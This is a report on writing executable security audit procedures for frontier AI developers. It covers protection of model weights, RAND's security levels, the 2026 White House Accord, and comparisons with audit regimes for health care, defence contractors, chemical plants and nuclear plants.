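# Writing Security Audit Procedures for Frontier AI Developers

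## What a security audit of an AI developer has to establish

In a security audit of an AI developer, people who did not build the company's defences examine whether it can keep its models, and the means of making them, out of the wrong hands. For each safeguard the company should have, the auditor decides whether it exists and works, and keeps the evidence for that decision. This report covers frontier developers, whose models match or exceed the most capable of their time. In 2026 they include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

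Several published frameworks list the safeguards. Much less has been written on what an auditor should do once inside the building.

### What the company protects

Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, get the most attention because anyone who copies them has the model. RAND (2024), a non-profit US research organisation whose vocabulary the field still uses, explained the concern by comparing costs. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, and the weights hold the result of that spending. Running a stolen copy would have cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief would also escape any monitoring the developer applies to its customers. By 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its day had already leaked and could not be recovered.

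A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a device can detect or slow a copy leaving the network. Research know-how is harder to contain, because an engineer can remember a model's design and many more people need to know it to do their jobs. For reasons like these, RAND limited its study to theft of the weights and excluded sabotage and the confidentiality of source code, training data and model design.

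An audit of the whole company must cover the training code and research findings as well as the weights, the computers that hold all of these, and the staff, buildings and suppliers through which an attacker might reach them. Many of RAND's recommended measures concern offices, laptops and suppliers, but only as routes to the weights. A company could follow them and still leave its best unpublished research in a shared folder.

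### From whom

RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the resources and skill behind an operation. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is the protection needed to stop the attacker class of the same number. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 has all the protections required for SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
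|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and experienced hackers spraying untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, best-effort encryption of weights, an access log |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making moderate-effort or untargeted attacks | Weights on servers only, keys in a key management system, mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | OC3: criminal syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist organisations, insiders | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
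| SL4 | OC4: the standard operations of leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | OC5: the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network (except for production use), eight independent layers |

RAND first includes insiders in its threat model at SL3, even though it considers them among the biggest risks to a company at SL2. In 2024, RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Work on a dedicated SL5 standard has since begun.

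To set the levels, the researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of getting at weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff to armed break-in. They scored how feasible each one would be, from 1 to 5, for each class of attacker against an average technology company. They then put measures against a given attack in the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry it out, and adjusted the result over rounds of expert comment. Most measures are therefore meant to stop a particular attack, and an auditor who knows which one can check whether the company's version would stop it. An audit that averages its scores will mislead, because strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. For example, excellent encryption of one copy of the weights does not protect a forgotten second copy on a less guarded server.

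The experts agreed closely on SL1 and SL2 but much less on the higher levels. Opinions on the top two levels ranged from the view that the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some insisted that the number of people authorised to access the weights must fall to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. An auditor who confirms every SL4 measure has confirmed that the company did what one group of experts thought would probably be enough. Establishing whether those measures would stop an intelligence agency requires a different kind of test.

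RAND calls its benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and offers them to inform security teams' decisions. The short labels in its lists are too vague to audit against. For example, software updates should be "moderately frequent" at SL1, "frequent" at SL2 and "very frequent" at SL3. RAND expands on its measures in an appendix, but an auditor would need a label like these to specify a number of days before judging whether a developer had met it.

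### Three activities that share a name

People use "AI audit" for at least three activities, and a company can do well in one while failing another.

Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as whether it can find software vulnerabilities or help someone make a pathogen. A developer could commission careful tests of this kind and still store the model's weights insecurely.

An audit can also certify a management system. ISO/IEC 27001, for information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, for AI, are international standards that require an organisation to assess its risks, assign responsibility, keep records and review its own performance. Certifiers examine some safeguards, but the certificate mainly shows that the organisation has an orderly process for choosing and maintaining them. A company can follow such a process and still choose weak safeguards, particularly if it never counted a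 foreign intelligence service among its risks.

The remaining activity, and the subject here, is verifying that a particular company's safeguards work. The auditor starts from a stated requirement, then inspects the company's systems directly, and sometimes attacks them, to try to find out whether the company meets that requirement.

### From a sentence to a check

Almost any security policy could include the sentence "access to weights is restricted", and every developer could truthfully affirm it. Even a company that lets four thousand employees read its weights has restricted access, because the public can't read them. The sentence doesn't specify who may have access, which copies of the weights it covers, or what evidence would show an auditor that it is false.

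Here is an illustrative check on the same subject, with invented numbers:

> On a date the auditor chooses without notice, the auditor watches an administrator export a list of every account, human or machine, that can read any stored copy of the weights. The auditor compares the list with that day's register of approved accounts, then picks 20 staff accounts that are not on the register and watches an attempt to read the weights from each one. The control passes if every account on the exported list is on the register, all 20 attempts fail, and all 20 appear in the access log within one hour.

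Most auditing terms can be explained with this example. The *control* is the safeguard under examination, here the rule on who may read the weights and the system that enforces it. The developer describes its controls, and how they meet the standard, in a *security plan*. Reviewers may work from a *review plan*, a guide to what a security plan must cover and what makes it acceptable. A reviewer with those two documents could discover that the developer forgot about machine accounts, but not that the developer ignores its own plan. Reviews on paper do miss such failures.

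*Evidence* is anything the auditor can cite to support the verdict, such as an exported list, a log entry, a configuration file, an interview, or a failed login the auditor witnessed. A list exported from the live system while the auditor watches is stronger evidence than a spreadsheet the company prepared the week before.

The whole passage is an attempt at an *executable procedure*, instructions exact enough that two competent auditors with the same access would do the same checks and reach the same verdict. The writer of a procedure has to set the *parameters*, which are the values a standard leaves open, such as the one-hour limit. The writer also has to break the requirement into *determination statements*, single statements that the auditor must find true or not true, such as "the register contains every account that can read the weights". If a statement is not true, the auditor records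 the failure, its evidence and its severity as a *finding*.

Even this version depends on a complete inventory of the copies, which somebody has to check separately, and it describes only one day. To establish *operating effectiveness*, meaning that the control worked all year and not just that it was well designed or installed, an auditor has to take a sample from the whole period.

### The White House Accord

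Demand for outside auditors rose quickly in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force and carries no penalties. According to the National Law Review, no federal agency is responsible for supervising compliance.

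The signatories committed themselves to four layers of control:

- The company runs internal controls that monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The areas named are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the controls must also ensure that models do not break into technical systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
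- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports of all these people and sees to it that problems get fixed.

The text contained no dates, but the companies agreed to some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December, by which time SpaceX had replaced xAI on the list. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates from the White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls, though the auditors have no deadline for finishing any work. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the end of January, a weaker commitment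 in wording quoted by Reuters.

Oddly, the deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for having any standards to audit against. Those standards will also be the company's own. Under the Accord, auditors assess whether controls "are operating as intended", which is the right kind of question for an audit, but on this timetable the company being audited decides what the controls are intended to do.

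Nor did the signatories settle what an auditor must test. The National Law Review found no technical standards for the audits in the text, no testing methods, no qualifications for auditors and no duty to publish results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* likewise noted that there is no common auditor and no single methodology. The companies have promised to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, so some of this may yet arrive. (Whether auditors whom the companies choose and pay can be independent is a further dispute.)

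The Accord leaves a larger gap on the security of the company itself. Every risk named in the four commitments, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, concerns the behaviour of models. "Cybersecurity" is listed with biosecurity and chemical threats as an area in which a model might be dangerous. The commitments don't mention theft of the weights, so an auditor could do everything the Accord describes without checking who can read them. A company could sensibly ask its auditor to cover this too, but the commitments don't require it.

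### State law

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders, and how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. As enacted, the law does not require developers to undergo an independent audit.

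New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, takes effect in January 2027. Like California's law, it is built around a published framework. Neither statute sets a security level or a method for testing one, but both give an auditor published statements about a developer's security to check.

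### The missing procedures

*AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 research agenda by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, says that frameworks for AI security, including RAND's levels, have multiplied, but that organisations and regulators still lack practical ways to verify compliance. It lists the development of "assessment and auditing protocols" seventh among the field's ten most important priorities.

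That rank came out of a small exercise. Five scoping interviews, from thirty invitations, helped to produce a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then met in a workshop, added ideas and scored each project for importance from 1 to 5. The organisers converted these scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the wording of the scoring guide, and took averages. Seven more experts estimated the effort that each project would need, and the researchers counted existing work from public sources. They then calculated

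cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

Audit protocols averaged 36.83 for importance, which ranked them eighth, then seventh after the organisers merged two higher-ranked projects. They ranked second for cost-effectiveness, behind a public hub for security resources.

The exact rank deserves little weight. If a single expert had raised their score for audit protocols from 4 to 5, the total on the converted scale would have risen by 90 points. With at most fourteen people scoring, the average would have risen by more than six, enough to move audit protocols from eighth to fourth. The experts also disagreed about this project more than about the average one. The cost-effectiveness score is uncertain too, because the researchers could count only published efforts, and any methods that audit firms keep private would lower the score if counted. Still,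 a well-informed group ranked audit protocols near the top of a list of 68 projects and thought they would be cost-effective.

Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments and audits to frontier developers, and two of them are co-founders with equity. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. The paper's disclosure statement acknowledges that several recommendations, including those on audit protocols, could expand the market for Irregular's services. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for overseeing AI agents, an interest relevant to other chapters. Independent peer reviewers received the full disclosure and looked specifically for bias in the method and the recommendations. Their review helps, but it can't show how participants would have voted in a workshop designed by people with no stake in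 the outcome. The 2024 study isn't independent confirmation, because Sella Nevo of RAND and Dan Lahav of Irregular worked on both. However, the National Law Review, which has no evident stake in the matter, found the same gap in the Accord.

Gekker and colleagues say an audit protocol should specify which documents the auditor needs, which technical tests to run, what to ask in interviews, how to sample and how to report, in enough detail for others to repeat the audit. It should test what the company has implemented as well as what it has written down. They also want research into whether such protocols turn up real vulnerabilities, whether different assessors reach consistent results, and whether companies that score well go on to suffer fewer incidents. Reliable tools for testing defences against many AI-specific attacks do not yet exist, and Gekker and colleagues would rather have a protocol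 state this limitation than claim to measure what nobody yet can.

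## What a review of security plans shows and what it misses

The easiest way to begin an audit is to read what the developer has written about its own security. How much that can settle depends on which of four questions the auditor wants to answer about a control:

- Is the plan adequate?
- Is the control installed?
- Did it work all year?
- Would it stop the attacker?

### One control, four questions

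Take the rule that people who leave the company lose their access to the weights. Suppose a developer writes in its security plan that the personnel department enters each leaver's last day in its system, which then disables the person's account within an hour. (The details are invented.)

*Is the plan adequate?* A reviewer can work on this question at a desk by looking for gaps. Contractors may never appear in the personnel system. A researcher may have set up machine accounts for training jobs, which keep running on their own keys after the researcher leaves. A larger gap is that an engineer who means to take the weights to a competitor will probably copy them before resigning, so the plan needs another control against that theft, such as a limit on copying that applies to everyone.

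To find out whether the control is installed, someone has to look at the system itself. The auditor could ask the company to create a fictitious employee with access to a harmless file stored beside the weights, and to enter a last day of employment. The auditor could then check whether the access is removed within an hour.

To check whether the control worked all year, the auditor samples the payroll list of everyone who left and compares when each person left with when their access ended. The list should come from payroll because the access system may have no record of the departures that matter, the ones nobody reported to it.

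To test whether the company's controls would stop an attacker, a tester plays a former engineer who kept a copy of a machine account's key and tries to read the model weights. The attempt might succeed even if the company closed every personal account on time.

An auditor can find a failure under any of these headings by reading the plan. If the plan leaves out machine accounts, for example, the auditor can tell that a former engineer could use one, without simulating an attack. Success is harder to establish, because a good plan shows only that the design is sound. To learn more, the auditor has to examine the systems or the records they produce.

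### Health care

The US health department has audited organizations both by visiting them and by reviewing their documents. Its Office for Civil Rights enforces the national rules for protecting patients' data that resulted from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). For years the office mostly followed up on complaints and breach reports. In its first proactive audits, in 2011 and 2012, it sent contractors to 115 insurers, care providers and clearinghouses that process health data.

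Only 13 of the 115 audited organisations had no findings or observations. Of the 59 care providers, 58 had at least one finding or observation about security. About two-thirds of the organisations had no complete and accurate analysis of the risks to their data, although the rest of a HIPAA security programme is supposed to follow from that analysis. The most common explanation was that the organisation hadn't known about the requirement. These results show that a legal duty is weak evidence of what organisations do in practice. They don't measure how much people exaggerate when they attest to their own security, because the audits didn't start from signed attestations.

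The next round, in 2016 and 2017, consisted mainly of desk reviews of documents that the organisations submitted. It covered 166 health organisations and 41 of their suppliers, according to Foley & Lardner's *OCR Says HIPAA Audits Will Resume*. *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program*, published by the department's inspector general (HHS OIG) in November 2024, found that the audits had assessed only 8 of the 180 requirements in the HIPAA rules. Only two of the eight concerned security, and the National Law Review identified them as risk analysis and risk management. HIPAA Journal noted that the office tested none of the physical or technical safeguards. The audits therefore had no step that would have revealed that a hospital kept its patient database in an unlocked room or that its whole staff shared one password.

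The narrow review was effective at finding inadequate documents. The office reported that only 14 per cent of the health organisations whose risk analyses it examined had substantially met the risk analysis requirement. But the audit covered only 8 requirements, so its results do not show whether organisations met the other 172.

Even so, the inspector general concluded that the office had met its legal duty to conduct periodic audits. Fierce Healthcare's *OCR missed opportunities to prevent health information breaches* reports that the office completed no compliance audits after 2017 in the period the inspector general reviewed. The office attributed the absence of new audits in 2022 to a lack of money.

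### The Pentagon's contractors

Defence contractors provide a more direct test of self-attestation. Those holding sensitive but unclassified military information on their own networks must follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of security requirements from the US standards agency. The Pentagon relied heavily on contractors to certify their own compliance, and in 2018 the Secretary of Defense asked the department's inspector general to check it.

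The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) started from 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. The auditors selected 26, then dropped 17 because their contracts had expired or involved no sensitive information, or because they kept that information on government systems. They added one contractor from an earlier audit. One of these ten used government equipment, so the auditors could assess contractors' own controls at nine.

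When the audit began, none of the nine required multifactor login on every workstation, though two fixed this during the audit. Two did not scan their networks for known vulnerabilities. Another six scanned but left vulnerabilities open for longer than their own policies or practices allowed. Six failed to protect sensitive files on removable drives, and three did not match people's access to their duties.

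The sample was small and the auditors did not draw it statistically, so nobody can turn these counts into a failure rate for the industry. The individual cases are more useful, because they show how a control that looks fine on paper can fail:

- Contractor J's policy was to fix serious vulnerabilities within 48 hours. Scans in August and December 2018 showed the same five still open.
- Contractor G's July scan found 638 vulnerabilities, of which 432 remained in September, including 37 rated critical. An official explained that keeping a full list of the unfixed ones would take too much effort.
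- Contractor H had bought a tool for recording activity on its network, and had set it up on 18 of more than 200 machines.
- Contractor H also locked accounts after three failed logins, but allowed three more attempts every 25 minutes. An attacker could make about 170 guesses a day for as long as they liked.

Contractor D gave every user of one sensitive system the same level of access. Users got it through informal emails and did not have to justify their need. The inspector general warned that access granted this way may outlast the need for it, as it can when an employee leaves.

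Some of the officials responsible for these contracts mistook contractors' paperwork for proof of compliance. One at the Missile Defense Agency believed that two contractors, including Contractor H, were fully compliant because each had written a security plan describing how it would address its weaknesses. A lawyer for a Navy command considered Contractor B's self-certification sufficient oversight, but auditors found that Contractor B had still not installed a fix available since 2011. The inspector general replied that security plans "do not provide a basis for determining" whether controls exist and operate as intended.

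A security plan can disclose weaknesses. Contractor I acknowledged in writing that it lacked multifactor login and listed the gap as something it planned to fix. The official who took such a plan as proof of compliance made the larger error.

### The stalled move to outside assessors

The Pentagon's remedy was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which outside assessors would examine many of the contractors that had vouched for their own security. Phase 1 relied mostly on self-assessments. Phase 2, which would have used outside assessors more widely, was due on 10 November 2026.

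Phase 2 did not begin because the Pentagon suspended it on 13 July for a 60-day review, as Wakeman reported in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (2026). A memo of 3 September told contracting officers to remove the requirement for outside assessments but keep the self-assessments. In October the department's reform task force outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but the pause was still in force when a House subcommittee held a hearing on 18 November. Contractors must still meet the underlying requirements. For now, the department checks this through self-assessments and evaluations led by government staff.

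Cost was the main complaint. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that the head of a five-person company told the hearing about a quote of just under $200,000 to prepare for an assessment, pay the assessor and make the necessary fixes. Witnesses also objected that officials mark too much information as sensitive, which forces companies to secure systems that don't need it. Neither complaint is evidence that self-assessment works. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that 75 per cent of respondents to a survey by Redspin, an assessment firm, saw value in certification beyond eligibility for contracts, though Redspin has an obvious interest in that answer.

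The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, raised a different problem, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Davies wants the programme to depend less on assessments made at a single point in time, which cannot show whether a control worked all year. (Nor does hiring an outsider guarantee a competent check, as a study of payment-card security scanners found.)

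### Chemical plants

The US Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) programme, which began in 2007, centred on approved security plans, followed by site inspections. Companies holding more than set amounts of listed chemicals reported them to the Department of Homeland Security, which sorted the high-risk sites into four tiers. For each high-risk site, the company then had to assess vulnerabilities and submit a security plan addressing 18 performance standards, including one on cybersecurity.

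If the plan looked satisfactory, the department authorised it provisionally. It gave final approval only after inspectors had visited the site to compare it with the plan. Inspectors returned later to check whether the company was still doing what it had promised, including the improvements it had scheduled for after approval.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2015 that 34 of the first 69 sites to receive a compliance inspection, the return visit after approval, were not fully compliant with their approved plans. All 69 had already had their plans reviewed and received a visit before approval. Many of the shortfalls may have been minor, but a regulator working from the approved plans alone would have found none of them.

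Approval also depends on the guidance reviewers use. In 2020 GAO found that the department had not updated its guidance on the standards, including the cybersecurity standard, for more than ten years. About 3,300 sites were relying on it. A reviewer could follow guidance from 2009 and approve a plan that didn't address the attacks of 2020, and an inspector could then confirm that the site had fully carried out the plan. Guidance that old would be close to useless for AI developers, whose attackers and systems both change faster.

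Congress then let the programme's legal authority expire on 28 July 2023, so the department could no longer require companies to follow their plans or inspect sites for compliance. The approved plans stayed on file, but they became weaker evidence of what was happening at the sites with each month that passed without inspections.

### Audit guidelines for model providers

There is already a set of audit steps written for companies that train AI models. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) comes from an industry body that publishes security frameworks, and lists steps for each control in the alliance's AI Controls Matrix. An auditor can act on a step without guessing if it names an object to examine, an action to perform and a result to expect. Here are six of the steps on access, keys and weights, in paraphrase:

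| Control and step | Object | Action | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRS-06: verify that termination procedures include immediate removal of access to model registries and development systems | Yes, the written procedures | Yes, read them | Partly: "immediate" has no time limit |
| IAM-07: review exceptions and delays in removing model contributors' access | Partly: no period or list of leavers | Partly: nothing to compare | No |
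| CEK-12: review key-rotation logs for who, when, which systems, and compliance with the rotation policy | Yes, the logs | Yes, look for the named entries | Yes, though the company sets the rotation period |
| CEK-13: review infrastructure to ensure that revoked keys are gone from containers, checkpoints and configuration files | Yes, the named locations | Partly: no search method | Yes, no revoked key remains |
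| CCC-04: for a sample of models, list who can alter them and test that unauthorised staff cannot | Yes, the models and their access lists | Yes, attempt a change | Yes, the attempt fails |
| MDS-08: review procedures for checking models against recorded checksums at least once a year | Yes, the procedures | Yes, read them | Partly: a yearly check, with no rule for a mismatch |

(A checksum is a short code computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file.)

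Much of the trouble comes from verbs that don't specify what the auditor should do. Under another control, HRS-05, the auditor should "confirm" that access to code repositories and model registries ends immediately when someone leaves. One auditor might do this by reading the policy and another by checking forty departures against the logs. Both would have followed the instruction, but they could easily reach opposite conclusions.

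CCC-04 is much better than the rest. It requires the auditor to obtain the complete population of models, check that list against other records, choose a sample, and try something that ought to fail. But it covers unauthorised changes, and a spy only needs to read the weights to steal them. The alliance includes access restrictions on weights among the things to confirm under this control, but the test it specifies covers retraining and altering models, so a company could pass while letting every employee download a copy. Checksums don't detect theft either, because copying a file leaves it unchanged.

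Some audit steps also contain plain editing errors. The control on restricting which tools an AI agent may use (IAM-18) comes with steps about users' consent to training on their data. The steps for secure file formats (MDS-13) are meant for a different kind of company, which connects models to applications. An auditor who followed either set literally would collect evidence about the wrong subject.

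The alliance does advise auditors to use professional judgement and adapt the steps, and it wrote them for model providers in general, most of which do not expect to be targeted by a foreign intelligence service. The steps would make a good start to a review plan. Someone checking the leaver rule against them would remember to ask about machine accounts and keys, which many security plans probably omit. Turning the steps into executable procedures would take much more writing.

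### Why read the plan at all

Despite this record, one reason for an auditor to review the plan is the low cost. The health department's desk reviews reached 207 organisations, while the Pentagon's inspector general assessed ten contractors, and officials at two defence agencies said they lacked the resources to check everyone. Plan review can be slow, and GAO estimated in 2013 that a backlog of about 3,120 chemical-site plans would take another seven to nine years to review. But there are only a handful of frontier developers.

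Reviewing plans also catches bad design while it is still easy to change. Suppose a developer plans to build a weight enclave, an isolated part of its network for the systems with direct access to the weights, and to limit how fast data can leave it. If the design puts the backup server outside the enclave, a reviewer can point this out in an afternoon. Moving the server after the developer has bought the hardware and started training on it might take months.

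The strongest argument for reading the plan is the case of the engineer who copies the weights before resigning. An auditor could find that the developer closed every leaver's account within minutes, all year, yet the weights would still have been stolen. More testing of the account-closure rule would not help, but a reviewer could have spotted the gap from the plan.

Proposals for AI developers tend to keep the security plan and add checks to it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares seven US security regimes, including those for chemicals and health care, and sketches three that might suit AI. In the most demanding of the three, developers would submit a security plan for government review and approval, then face inspections, continuing audits and simulated attacks by government testers. Nuclear regulators also approve a plan before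 they inspect against it.

A risk of approving a plan is that someone later reads the approval the way the Missile Defense Agency official read those contractors' plans. A reviewer can reduce that risk by limiting the verdict to the design and attaching a list of the plan's factual claims that an inspector still has to check. For the leaver rule, the list would include the one-hour limit, the link from the personnel system to the access system, and the closure of contractors' accounts.

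## How nuclear and electricity regulators get from a rule to an inspection

The US regulators of nuclear plants and the electricity grid both start with rules too broad to test, and both processes end with someone asking a company for a particular record about a particular machine or employee. Several documents in between supply much of the detail that AI security standards lack. Both systems include a version of the leaver rule, so a reader can follow one requirement from the regulation to the check.

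### From the nuclear rule to an approved plan

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, issued its cyber security rule, 10 CFR 73.54, in 2009. The rule, available in eCFR as *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, takes a few minutes to read. Operators must "provide high assurance that digital computer and communication systems and networks are adequately protected" against attacks up to the design basis threat, the NRC's official description of the attacker a plant must withstand. They must identify which digital systems matter to safety, security and emergency response, protect them, and write a plan explaining how. The rule doesn't mention accounts, passwords or departing staff.

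Guidance adds detail to the rule. The NRC publishes its own guidance as Regulatory Guide 5.71. A draft revision, NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors*, describes it as an approach that agency staff consider acceptable, so an operator may propose something else but will have to persuade them. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, wrote an alternative, NEI 08-09, which the NRC also accepted. Regulatory Guide 5.71 and NEI 08-09 each list 147 controls. Of the 55 operating plants, 54 based their plans on NEI 08-09 and one on the NRC's guide, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026).

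Each operator adapted its chosen template to its site and sent the plan to the NRC. Once the NRC had approved a plan, it added a condition to the plant's licence requiring the operator to carry the plan out, so inspectors could enforce what the operator had written. Operators can still revise their plans without asking the NRC first, as long as the revision doesn't make the plan less effective.

NRC staff assess licence applications using the Standard Review Plan (NUREG-0800), a very long manual covering subjects from earthquakes to staff training, with cyber security plans in Section 13.6.6. A typical section lists the topics the reviewer must examine, the criteria for accepting the applicant's proposals, the steps of the review, and the sort of conclusion the reviewer should write. The manual is the best-known example of a review plan, and it is meant to make different reviewers treat the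 same application alike. However, it is designed for judging applications, and the plant described in an application may not have been built yet.

Inspectors need separate procedures because the NRC approves an operator's cybersecurity plan without reading the instructions that employees will follow. Under paragraph (f) of the cyber rule, operators must write detailed procedures for carrying out the plan, but they need not submit them. The procedures are instead "subject to inspection by NRC staff on a periodic basis". This division of labour is sensible because it avoids a licensing review for every minor change, such as a new login screen.

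Here is what each document contributes to the leaver rule:

| Document | Who writes it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| The rule, 10 CFR 73.54 | The NRC | "Implement security controls to protect the assets" |
| NEI 08-09, control D1.2 | The industry, with NRC acceptance | Review accounts against the access list and act on what the review finds |
| The plant's cyber security plan | The operator, with NRC approval | The time allowed for removing a leaver's credentials |
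| Inspection procedure 71130.10, section 03.02.d | NRC staff | "Verify that the licensee has established access controls" |
| The same procedure, section 03.05.b (voluntary) | NRC staff | Count the cases in which removal took longer than the plan allows |

The wording becomes more exact in the operator's plan, which sets the time limit, the parameter an auditor most needs. The compulsory inspection step is vaguer than the plan it is supposed to check, and the exact version of that step is optional.

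### A week at the plant

Inspectors work from NRC's *Inspection Procedure 71130 Attachment 10 Cybersecurity* (71130.10), which the agency reissued on 24 March 2026. Every three years, two NRC inspectors and an outside specialist spend a week at each plant, doing about 70 hours of direct inspection. Before 2026, the visits took place every two years and the team had a second specialist.

At least 120 days before the visit, the inspection team asks the operator for general information about its cyber security programme. The team uses the answers to choose which devices to inspect, and asks about those devices eight weeks before the visit. On the Friday before it arrives, it sends a third request about anything still unclear. The inspectors then spend three and a half days walking through the plant, interviewing staff and debating possible problems. They settle their findings and present them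 to the operator on the fifth day.

The sample is three critical systems, meaning systems whose failure or misuse could affect safety, security or emergency response. The inspectors choose one from each of three groups: safety, "important to safety" and security. They look first for systems that have changed since the last visit. For the first two groups they can also use a number from the plant's risk model called the Birnbaum value:

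Birnbaum value ≈ yearly frequency of core damage if the component has failed − yearly frequency if it works.

As an invented example, suppose the model estimates core damage at 2 in 100,000 per year with a certain pump controller working and 5 in 100,000 with it broken. The Birnbaum value is the difference, 3 in 100,000. The NRC treats anything above 1 in a million as significant for risk, so this controller is at thirty times that threshold and is a good candidate for inspection. No such calculation exists for a gate lock or an alarm, because nobody knows how often intruders will try the gate. Inspectors instead ask what the plant would have to do if it lost a security system, such as posting extra guards.

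Inspecting three systems chosen for their importance is a reasonable use of a week, but estimating how often controls fail across the plant would take a different kind of sample.

The procedure directs inspectors to verify that the operator has established policies and procedures for controlling access to those systems, including one for periodically reviewing the list of authorised people. An inspector could do most of this by reading documents, because the procedure doesn't require anyone to pull the records of people who recently left.

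Section 03.05.b contains a better check. An operator may choose to give the NRC a set of performance figures, including the number of times it took too long "to disable and to remove user credentials" after somebody left or changed duties. The operator should also supply the data needed to validate the figures. This is close to a determination statement and lacks only a maximum acceptable number of late removals.

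Inspectors can skip some important matters. Incident response, staff training and changes to the security plan are all in section 03.04, which the minimum inspection doesn't require. The NRC has been directing its inspectors to do the minimum unless they have a reason to do more.

Operators can also shorten the visit by staging a realistic cyber attack on a replica of their network. If the NRC observes the attack at least 120 days before the inspection, the planned inspection time falls from about 70 hours to about 45. The inspectors first have to agree that the replica matches the plant's real network and that the attack seriously challenged it. A successful test can be enough to show that the plant's layered defences work.

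Weaknesses that the operator finds through its own testing do not go into the inspection report, so operators have less reason to stage an easy test. However, this also means the public does not learn what the tests found, even if the operator receives the shorter inspection.

### Resident inspectors, indicators and colours

As well as sending inspectors on visits, the NRC stations full-time resident inspectors at the plants. They walk the site, read the daily logs and sit in on meetings. The NRC has a long-standing policy of reassigning them after seven years at most, so that they don't become too attached to the people they inspect. Residents are generalists and would not normally examine a firewall, but they know which departments are struggling, and the cyber team consults them when deciding what to inspect.

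Operators also report performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, under rules in chapter 0608 of the NRC's inspection manual. Indicators are useful for events that happen often enough to count, but much less useful for rare disasters, since a plant that is careless about security may report zero intrusions for decades, just as a careful one may.

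When inspectors find a problem, the NRC grades it by how much it adds to the risk of an accident. The method is in chapter 0609, which the NRC revised on 30 April 2026. For problems affecting reactor safety, the traditional scale runs:

| Colour | Increase in the yearly frequency of core damage |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in a million |
| White | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
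| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

Indicators use the same colours. A plant with nothing worse than green gets the normal programme of inspections, and worse colours lead to extra inspections and eventually a shutdown. The same lapse can get different grades depending on the device affected. For example, a forgotten account on a device that can trip the reactor is much worse than one on a device that can't.

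The NRC rates security findings under a separate scheme, because the calculation above would need the probability of an attack. After each cyber inspection, the team also presents its findings to a Cyber Security Issues Forum of headquarters staff and managers from the other regions, who compare them with findings at other plants. The inspecting region may then change a finding's severity or drop it. The final report is due 45 days after the inspection.

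### Mock attacks on the guards

The NRC's most direct test of security is the force-on-force exercise, in which a mock terrorist team attacks a plant. By law, the agency must run one at each nuclear power plant at least every three years. The attackers carry weapons fitted with lasers and try to reach a target set, which is a group of equipment whose combined loss would lead to a release of radiation. One shift of guards tries to stop them while a second shift protects the plant against real attacks.

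This is a good test because the result is hard to dispute. If the attackers "destroy" a complete target set, the plant's defences failed, however good the guards' training records are. The test is limited, though, because the guards know roughly when the attack is coming and safety rules prevent much of what real attackers would do.

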